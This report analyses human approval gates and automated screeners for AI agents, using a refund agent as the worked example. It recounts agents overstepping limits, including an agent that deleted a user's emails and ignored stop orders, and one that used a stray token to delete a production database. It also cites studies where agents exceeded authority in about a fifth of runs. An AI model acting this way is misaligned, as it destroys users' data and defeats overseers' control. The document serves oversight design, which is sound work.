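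| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have replaced all three and may have smaller gaps. But a firm that used GPT's estimates without adjusting them would have set p at 27% when the actual value was 65%.

A firm can correct this kind of bias if it has outcomes to compare with the agent's stated confidence. If the agent was right only 60% of the times it said "90% sure", the firm treats "90%" as 60% from then on. Confidence is calibrated when the stated and actual rates match. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT's estimates in a similar way, and the average gap fell from 0.42 to 0.01.

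Calibrated confidence can still be useless for choosing which cases to review. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always gives its average success rate as its confidence. For example, a refund agent that is right 98% of the time could write "98%" on every proposal, and reviewers still wouldn't know which ones to check. GPT's estimates were only slightly more informative. Given one working solution and one failed one, they ranked the working one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recalibration doesn't change the ranking. Training may help more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the outcome, and its early estimates became good enough to sort tasks by risk, though only with small models in text-based environments.

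A model's estimated accuracy has to be compared with its actual accuracy separately for each type of case, because opposite errors can cancel out in the overall figure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

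Until the agent's confidence passes such a check, the retailer can set p for each type of refund from its own review records. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) notes that tests with planted errors can't supply this number, because the tester chose how many errors to plant.

### When reviewers' attention runs out

So far d has been a fixed number, but it probably falls as a reviewer works through more cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens then. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Software scored each action's risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was:

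r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

At that capacity, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was reviewed. The extra reviews mostly wasted the reviewer's attention, and they delayed some dangerous actions until the reviewer was already tired. When capacity doubled to 50, the safest policy sent 72% of actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% under full review.

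Turan simulated reviewer fatigue with an assumed formula instead of measuring it in people, and the advantage of reviewing less follows from that formula. Turan also judged which actions were dangerous. Three AI personas relabelled the actions to test how far people might disagree about risk, and they agreed only moderately. Two thirds of the actions counted as dangerous, compared with 2% of the retailer's refunds, so the experiment's percentages don't apply to the retailer. The idea of accounting for reviewer fatigue came from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which also simulated the fatigue.

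There is better evidence that people get worse over a session. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. This corresponds to a rise in false rejections at a gate, so tiredness may raise the gate's cost as well as lower its benefit. Reviewers' expectations could matter too. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers told to expect a 3% error rate, when the real rate was 30%, checked less and let more errors through.

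Reviewing a small refund therefore costs the retailer more than €3.49 if it makes the reviewer less careful with the next large one. With 100 reviews a week and a detection rate of 60%, the gate prevents about €1,032 in losses. If reviewing all 1,000 refunds lowered the detection rate to 13.6%, the gate would prevent only €332 in losses and require ten times the work.

Yu and colleagues prove that when reviewers lack the attention for every review worth its cost, the firm should start with the cases that have the largest expected saving. Suppose the reviewers can handle 60 refunds a week with care. They should review the ten large refunds first, for a net saving of about €57 each. Medium refunds save €1.31 each on average, and the retailer should use the remaining 50 reviews on those most likely to be wrong. The agent's confidence only needs to rank the refunds correctly to guide that choice.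 *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence could do this even when it was far too high to use as a probability.

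## Placing the gate in the workflow and making it binding

Once the retailer has decided which refunds a person will review, it has to decide when in the agent's work to put the review. An early gate can stop a bad task before it starts, but the reviewer sees few details. If the gate comes late, the reviewer can see the exact payment, but the agent may already have done other things that nobody can undo. Wherever the gate is, it also has to work when the agent fails to follow instructions, so instructing the agent to wait is not enough.

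### Where a gate can go

| Position | In the refund workflow | What the reviewer can still prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent lists which customers it intends to refund and why | The whole task | The exact amounts may not exist yet |
| Each tool call | Every lookup, payment and message | Any single step | About five requests per refund |
| Finished output | The completed reply and refund form | Any error in them, unless the agent has already acted | Wasted work if the approach was wrong |
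| Batch | One list of the afternoon's refunds | Duplicates and repeated errors, as well as single bad refunds | Every refund waits for the list, and one click can approve them all |
| Last step before an effect that nobody can undo | The payment and reply, just before they go out | That payment and that reply | Someone has to know which step it is |
| Delayed execution with a cancel window | Payments wait in a queue until evening | Anything that someone notices in time | A delay for everyone, and no protection if nobody looks |

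A plan is quick to review, and people seem to take reviewing it seriously. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts, in figures discussed in the next section. However, the agent writes its plan before it has read everything. "Refund the customers who returned lamps" may be a sound plan even if the agent later pays €400 for one lamp, so approving the plan shouldn't also authorise the payments.

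Approving each tool call gives the reviewer exact details, most of which don't matter. For one refund, the agent reads the message, the order and the returns policy, then makes the payment and sends the reply. Approving every step would mean 500 requests a week for the medium and large refunds alone, 300 of them only for permission to read something. The reviewer may also miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps.

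Reviewing the finished output works for drafts and code, which have no effect until someone sends or deploys them. The review comes too late if the agent has already acted, for example by emailing a supplier while researching a report.

Railway, which hosts other firms' software and databases, offers a form of batch approval. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's customers can add a service, change a setting and remove a database without any of it taking effect until they deploy. Before deploying, they see a list of all the changes and can discard the ones they don't want.

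*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's instructions for Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. They required Operator to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as submitting a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart. This keeps the number of questions low, as long as the designer correctly identifies which steps have outside effects.

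Delayed execution works best when nobody needs the result immediately. Railway's dashboard waits 48 hours before it deletes a database, and the wait costs little more than storage. Delaying a refund is harder to justify. Bad small refunds cost the retailer about €720 a week. If each delay cost €1 in customer contacts, delaying all 900 refunds would cost €900 a week, more than the €720 it could save on average. Delaying refunds until evening makes sense only if hardly any customers notice, which is plausible because card refunds often take days to arrive anyway.

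### The retailer's gates

For medium and large refunds, the retailer puts one gate immediately before the payment and reviews the payment and the reply as a single proposal. With separate gates, a reviewer could cut the payment to €200 while the customer still received a reply promising €400. Placing the gate this late has very little downside because the agent has only read and drafted things by then. A promise outside the returns policy needs a gate just before the agent sends it, because the message itself may create the obligation.

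Small refunds wait in the evening queue with their replies. About 180 refunds, worth €7,200 in total, build up each day. Nobody reviews them one by one, but software alerts a team leader if the total looks unusual, and the team leader can cancel the whole queue. This gives the retailer some protection against a misread policy without adding 900 reviews per five-day week.

An occasional bulk job needs two gates. Suppose the retailer recalls a faulty lamp and the agent has to refund 300 buyers. The team leader first approves the plan, where a mistake in the rule for who qualifies is easiest to see. The leader then checks the finished list before the agent pays anyone, because a buyer who appears twice is visible only there.

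### Confirmation, supervision and refusal in Operator

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes three kinds of control, assigned by how much harm an action could do and how easily it could be reversed. Operator asked for confirmation before actions such as purchases, emails and deletions. On sensitive sites such as email, it required active supervision, pausing whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It refused some tasks, including bank transfers and share trading.

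Before adding these controls, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI says confirmations cut the risk by about 90%, which looks optimistic. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. If it asks just as often when it has made an error, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were asked to confirm for the risk to fall by 90%.

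Even perfect reviewers would not catch the other 8%, because Operator itself decided when to ask for confirmation. At that rate, eight of the retailer's 100 medium and large refunds would go out each week without review. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor asked for confirmation 91% of the time overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 100% of the time for financial transactions. The successor refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of Operator. Newer models may do better on both measures, but a payment system can require approval every time, however reliable the model is.

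### Confirmation and return of control in Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock, the AI platform of Amazon's cloud division AWS, lets developers choose whether the agent or the company's own application carries out an action after the user has seen it. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* uses the example of an agent that books time off for employees. With user confirmation, the employee sees the request and clicks "confirm" or "reject", and the agent makes the booking if the employee confirms. With return of control, the agent only prepares the request, and the company's application shows it as an editable form and makes the booking.

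The lamp refund needs return of control, because the reviewer has to change €400 to €200. This takes more development work and moves the final check from the agent to the application. In AWS's example, the agent checks a request for three days off against a balance of five. If the employee then changes three days to 100, only the application can catch the error. The retailer's payment system must likewise check the edited amount against the order, in case a reviewer types €2,000 instead of €200.

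AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends these two patterns mainly for cases where the person using the agent is also the approver. For the refund agent, that person would be the customer, who has an incentive to confirm a €400 refund for one lamp. The retailer therefore needs a separate queue for its own reviewers.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue also told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison (2026). The method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. On the real inbox, OpenClaw trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing Yue a plan.

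Yue says the real inbox was too large for the model's working memory, so the software compacted the conversation, replacing the earlier part with a summary that left out the instruction to wait. This is Yue's own diagnosis, but it is plausible and explains why the problem did not appear in the test inbox.

Telling the agent to stop didn't work either. Screenshots show Yue asking at 6:00 PM what OpenClaw was doing, then ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept running commands. Yue had to run to the computer hosting it. OpenClaw could delete emails the whole time, and both the instruction to wait and the orders to stop were only messages to the model. A dependable stop control has to work regardless of what the model does, for example by cancelling the agent's access to the mailbox.

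### The deleted database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found an access token, a code that works like a password, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions, and the deletion took nine seconds.

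PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Crane says Cursor's own instructions also forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane's title refers to a message in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. That message is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a convincing explanation afterwards whatever the cause.

Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, confirms the main facts. The token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, deleted the volume at once. The dashboard would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Crane believed the backups were gone and restored a three-month-old copy, but Abdelwahab says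 the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

Each company had reason to blame the other, so the points they agree on are the most reliable. They agree that the token had more permissions than it needed and that the API carried out the deletion immediately. The lack of a delay also affected human users. A customer deleted the wrong volume through the API on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

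### How often agents exceed their authority

Incidents like these show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not how often they do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by researchers mainly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, tests this. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked and turned them into 286 tasks, each with an instruction, completion criteria, and specific actions that would exceed the instruction. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post there from the user's account.

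The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three software frameworks. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst.

The rate barely changed with more reasoning, at 19.3% with low effort and 19.1% with high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, it was higher under ordinary, harmless pressures (23.5%) than when the task contained malicious instructions (17.6%). Even among completed runs, 19.1% included a forbidden action, so a retailer that checks only whether customers got their refunds would miss such cases.

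Agents could also ask questions of a simulated user, who refused any forbidden action they proposed. Agents that asked something before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% when they didn't ask. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents violations, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are clearer. Even if asking does help, a 14.0% violation rate is far too high for payments.

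The study is most useful for showing what happens when instructions are the only barrier. Its 19.2% isn't an estimate for ordinary office work, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations where agents had already gone wrong, and 242 of the 286 tasks are generated variations on the originals. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

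### Enforcing the gate outside the model

If the refund agent holds the payment system's access token, it can pay refunds without asking for approval. The retailer should give the token to a separate payment service and let the agent submit only proposals. The service pays only when it finds a matching approval, so the agent can't pay an unapproved refund even if it loses its instructions, misunderstands them or follows a malicious email.

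AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes the same arrangement, in which a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against written policies. It sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may take while notifying an operator, and those that need approval. Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing can have a similar gate. OpenAI tells developers that their application supplies the code that performs each allowed action, so that code can check for approval first.

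The policies need a clear order of priority. In the policy language that AWS recommends for insurance and benefit claims, a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The retailer could permit small refunds but forbid any payment to a card other than the original. A €40 refund to a different card would then fail, even though it is small.

Software should also use fixed rules to decide which proposals need approval. AWS warns against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because a customer's email could cause both to misclassify a refund as routine. The payment service should take the order value, original card and number of recent refunds from the retailer's database. If it relied on the agent's description, an agent that described a €5,000 refund as "small" could bypass the gate.

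The retailer also has to look for other routes to the same action. PocketOS's agent found other credentials in a file, so it didn't need the ones for its own task. Building the gate therefore includes searching for tokens on any machine the agent can read and limiting what each token can do.

### From proposal to payment

The approval process works as a state machine, so each request is in exactly one state and can move only to certain others.

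| State | What the software stores | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The exact proposal and the agent's place in the task | Approval, an edit that creates a new version, rejection or timeout |
| Approved | The version approved, the reviewer and an expiry time | One execution, or expiry |
| Executing | A unique key for this payment | Completion, or a retry with the same key |
| Closed | The result | Nothing; another attempt needs a new proposal |

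When the agent proposes the €400 lamp refund, the software has to save its progress. In AWS's version, the workflow pauses and issues a token that identifies this request. An approval application shows the request to the reviewer, then returns the token with the decision. The application holds the credentials, so the reviewer doesn't need direct access to the workflow. Cloudflare uses a different method for agents that write and run code. Its software records the pending call and stops the program. After approval, it runs the program again from the beginning, but takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them.

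The approval must cover the exact order, card, amount, currency and reply. The software can turn these into a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any detail changes, and the payment service can compare fingerprints before paying. Without this check, the agent could get approval for €200 and then send €400. When the reviewer edits the amount, the software creates a new version with its own fingerprint, and the approval applies only to that version.

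Some firms will want standing approvals for routine actions. AWS advises limiting each one to a specific command, resource or pattern of values, and making it easy to find and revoke. It advises against approving every future action of one type. High-risk actions should either be ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals.

A timeout limits how long a request waits for an answer, while an expiry time limits how long an approval stays valid. Suppose a reviewer approves the lamp refund on Monday, but the payment system is down until Thursday. By then, telephone staff may already have refunded the customer. If the approval had expired on Monday evening, someone would have to check again.

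AWS recommends that unanswered requests go to a second reviewer or end in a safe default, usually blocking the action. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. For refunds, blocking protects the retailer more than the customer, who may be owed the money and may take silence as a refusal. The retailer should therefore hold the payment but keep the case open and pass it to a manager.

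Retries can cause a second payment. If the payment service sends €200 and the connection drops before it reports success, the workflow may try again. A unique key prevents this if the payment provider stores the key and ignores any repeat request that uses it. A log like Cloudflare's prevents most repeats, but not if the software crashes after making the payment and before logging it.

The agent must not be able to approve its own proposals, so its login shouldn't work in the approval application. An employee who asks the agent for an exceptional refund shouldn't approve it either. For actions that need several approvers, Cloudflare's sample code rejects a second approval from the same user, but its sample approval screen sends the name "admin" with every approval. A real system should take the reviewer's identity from their login, since otherwise one person could approve under several names.

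Finally, the software writes each decision to an audit log. AWS lists the reviewer's identity, the action, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the notification and the response. Cloudflare calls its sample log immutable, but its table definition doesn't prevent later changes, so the retailer should keep the log where neither the agent nor the reviewers can edit it. The log should also record when the reviewer opened each request, so the retailer can see whether someone spent two seconds or two minutes on a €5,000 refund. The time since the notification isn't enough because it includes any wait in the queue.

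## How often reviewers catch bad actions, and when software should screen first

In the refund calculation, the gate on medium refunds saves money if reviewers catch 60% of bad proposals but loses money if they catch 13.6%. The 60% was an assumption, while the 13.6% comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made an automated screener the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. An automated screener is software, often another AI model, that lets routine proposals through and blocks or escalates the rest.

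### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its screener, auto mode, on the same commands.

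| | Screener blocked | Screener allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the screener stopped 89%. With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. Adding the testers' judgement to the screener's would have helped very little, because the testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the screener allowed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

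People also did worse in longer sessions, a decline like the one Turan's simulation assumed. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the screener's rate stayed flat. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

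### What approval rates can show

A firm can't tell from approval rates alone whether its reviewers are paying attention. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but most prompts concern harmless commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too. If 2% of the retailer's refunds are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and one who never looks approves 100%. Software can have a high approval rate too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's screener for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the actions it received in a sample of the company's own traffic.

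Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, a higher rate than for prompts to approve a single action. Part of the difference is probably taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan but has little reason to dislike a command that lists files.

People's avoidance of the prompts is better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files, and automatic approval had contributed to the damage in 80 of them. Those reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because they include only cases where damage occurred. At the retailer, the separate payment service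 prevents reviewers from switching the gate off, but they can still approve refunds without reading them.

### Would refund reviewers do better?

Anthropic sells the screener, ran the comparison and published the result when it announced the new default. Willison, an independent programmer, agrees that asking people to confirm every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But Willison notes that the screener would have missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions.

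The testers also had little reason to care about the outcome, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing could break. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that having a stake in the outcome matters in research on automation bias. In the studies it collected, experts doing tasks from their own work showed little or no automation bias, while much of the strong evidence for the bias came from paid online workers with no stake in the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said they examined an agent's requests more closely when the task was important or the consequences serious. People may overstate their diligence, but a developer would plausibly look harder at a command aimed at their own database.

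A refund is easier to read than a shell command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. A refund request can show €400 next to an order with one returned lamp. But the testers missed even clearly dangerous commands, and a €400 refund on a lamp order looks normal unless the reviewer compares the amount with the order.

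An independent experiment with plain-language requests found a much higher detection rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. While 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, which many people might welcome, the rate is about 68%.

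That is close to the 60% assumed for the refund reviewers, but the study's design probably helped participants catch bad actions. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, compared with 2% of refunds, and the participants made only 18 decisions, too few to tire them much.

Yan gave a second group a screener that referred suspicious actions to the participant instead of blocking them. The screener flagged all seven bad actions, along with three legitimate ones, but participants blocked only 53.9% of the bad actions, no better than the people who had answered every prompt. A screener that only refers actions to a person can stop only the ones that person rejects.

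A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the actions when asked. People in all three groups reported having a lot of control, so reviewers' confidence in a gate is poor evidence that it works.

### Automation bias in medicine and data labelling

Reviewers at a gate see the agent's answer before they form their own, and in medicine a wrong answer can greatly reduce their accuracy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

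*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a milder effect in pathology, with an automation bias rate of about 7%. AI help improved participants' performance overall. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but there may have been too few cases to detect a difference.

How much work it takes to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. At the refund gate, approving €400 takes one click, while changing it to €200 means editing the amount, the reply and perhaps a reason field.

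Detection rates differ so much between tasks that the retailer can't use a rate from any of these studies as its own. Even skilled people can have a low detection rate, so the retailer shouldn't assume 60% without checking.

### How the screener decides

Claude Code applies fixed rules before the screening model reviews an action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a rule can block an action, require a person's approval or, if the rule is narrow enough, allow the action. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder also run without screening. The model reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.

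The screening model receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could otherwise persuade the screening model to make a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly agreed. In Anthropic's tests, adding this information also made the screening model less accurate.

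Without them, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the screener can't check whether the agent looked that number up or invented it. A refund screener would have the same problem, because it needs the order and the returns policy to work out the right amount. The retailer should supply both from its own database, without passing them through the agent.

An early version worked in two stages. A quick first check, tuned to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic staff. A slower check then reconsidered only the flagged actions, which reduced the false blocks to 0.4%. But it also increased the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases.

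The screener is meant to always refuse some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Firms can add their own refusals, and the retailer would add refunds to a different card. A user can also type "don't push", and the screener will treat that as a boundary. But Anthropic warns that the software can lose the boundary when it shortens a long conversation, as in Yue's account of the deleted emails, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold.

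When the screener blocks something, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. The user therefore reviews cases that the software has repeatedly blocked. Fewer interruptions may leave the user more alert, but Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had flagged. At the retailer, a repeated block should go to someone with time to investigate, and the refund should stay blocked until that person finds a good reason to release it.

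OpenAI's Codex follows a similar pattern. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues present as illustrative, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, an area with restricted access. The screener examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In tests on invented cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the screener refused 90.3%, close to Anthropic's 89%, although each company tested its own product on its own cases.

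### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that scored 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups differed at every level of severity.

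This comparison is useful because it covers real work, but it wasn't a randomised trial. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for more dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain more production-level harm even if both methods of review were equally good.

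The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in auto mode even if both modes were equally safe. The result agrees with the controlled study, but it can't show how much of the gap the screener caused.

### What the screener misses

The screener allowed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. In the earlier test, it missed 17% of the 52 real cases, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screener had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A refund screener could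 make the same mistake if a team leader wrote "sort this customer out" and the agent proposed a €5,000 refund.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. The 13.6% figure is compatible with this advice, because the study measured ordinary clicking through a stream of prompts rather than careful review of one important change. But the study gives no evidence that careful review works better.

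A screener looks most promising for small refunds, where a human gate would cost far more than it saved. Suppose a refund screener matched the early version of auto mode, catching 83% of bad proposals and blocking 0.4% of good ones. Of the 900 small refunds a week, it would hold about 15 bad ones and four good ones. Checking those 19 would cost about €57, and the retailer would avoid about €600 in losses if staff kept the bad ones blocked.

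The same screener would make the other gates less worthwhile. Only about 0.35% of the refunds that passed it would be bad. A reviewer who catches 60% of bad refunds would then prevent €0.83 of loss per medium refund, well below the gate's €3.49 cost, and about €10 per large refund. If reviewers caught only 5% of the screener's misses, as Anthropic's testers did, even the gate on large refunds would lose money on average.

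The retailer shouldn't remove any gates based on this calculation. The rates come from coding, and a screener built on the same model as the agent might misread the returns policy in the same way. Reviewers may also check less carefully once they know that software has screened everything first. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a related study of clinicians, found that when the AI withheld its less certain predictions, automation bias did less harm overall, but clinicians missed more cases they should have caught (false negatives).

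### The objection that a gate only moves the blame

At ten large refunds a week, the retailer can expect about ten bad ones a year. If reviewers catch 13.6% of those, about nine still go out, each with a reviewer's name on the approval. Managers can then blame the reviewer, even though the managers chose the agent, the workload and the screen.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. He says that requiring them to do so creates a false sense of security and shifts blame from those who bought and deployed the system to frontline staff. The argument applies with some force to any firm that adds an approval point because it wants a named person to answer for the action.

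Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers get worse at the job by doing it, because people who mostly approve a machine's work get less practice at doing that work. They are therefore least prepared when the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The argument concerns skills that fade over months, which Anthropic's study of single sessions didn't measure. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on evidence from other kinds of automation and on developers' own accounts, so the size of the effect at approval gates is unknown.

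Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's success in learning to judge search results doesn't show that they will adapt to overseeing agents. A search engine leaves the user to evaluate a page, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a long task. They accept that better explanations and logs help, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much, and does nothing for someone who has been approving requests all day. They therefore also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without the AI.

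Approval gates can still be useful despite this objection. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of bad large refunds prevents more loss than the reviews cost, unless screening software has already removed most of the bad refunds. The CMA would still hold a British firm responsible, whoever approved the action, but the firm's managers can discipline the reviewer.

Green would require institutions to justify both the algorithm and the oversight before using them, with evidence that the oversight works. A company can apply this without waiting for a law. The manager who owns the refund gate would be accountable for its detection rate and the reviewers' workload, while reviewers would be accountable only for decisions they had the time, information and authority to make. The company can hold the manager accountable for the detection rate only if it knows what that rate is.

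### Measuring a firm's own reviewers

A planted error is a bad proposal that the firm inserts on purpose, and never executes, to measure the detection rate. The number needed depends on the rate, d, and on the acceptable margin of error, e. At 95% confidence it is:

n = 1.96² · d(1 − d) / e²

For a rate near 60% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92. Suppose the retailer plants 92 bad refunds and the reviewers stop 55. The true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is above the 44% that the gate on medium refunds needs. If they stopped 46, the range would be about 40% to 60%, which includes 44%, so the retailer would have to plant more before deciding.

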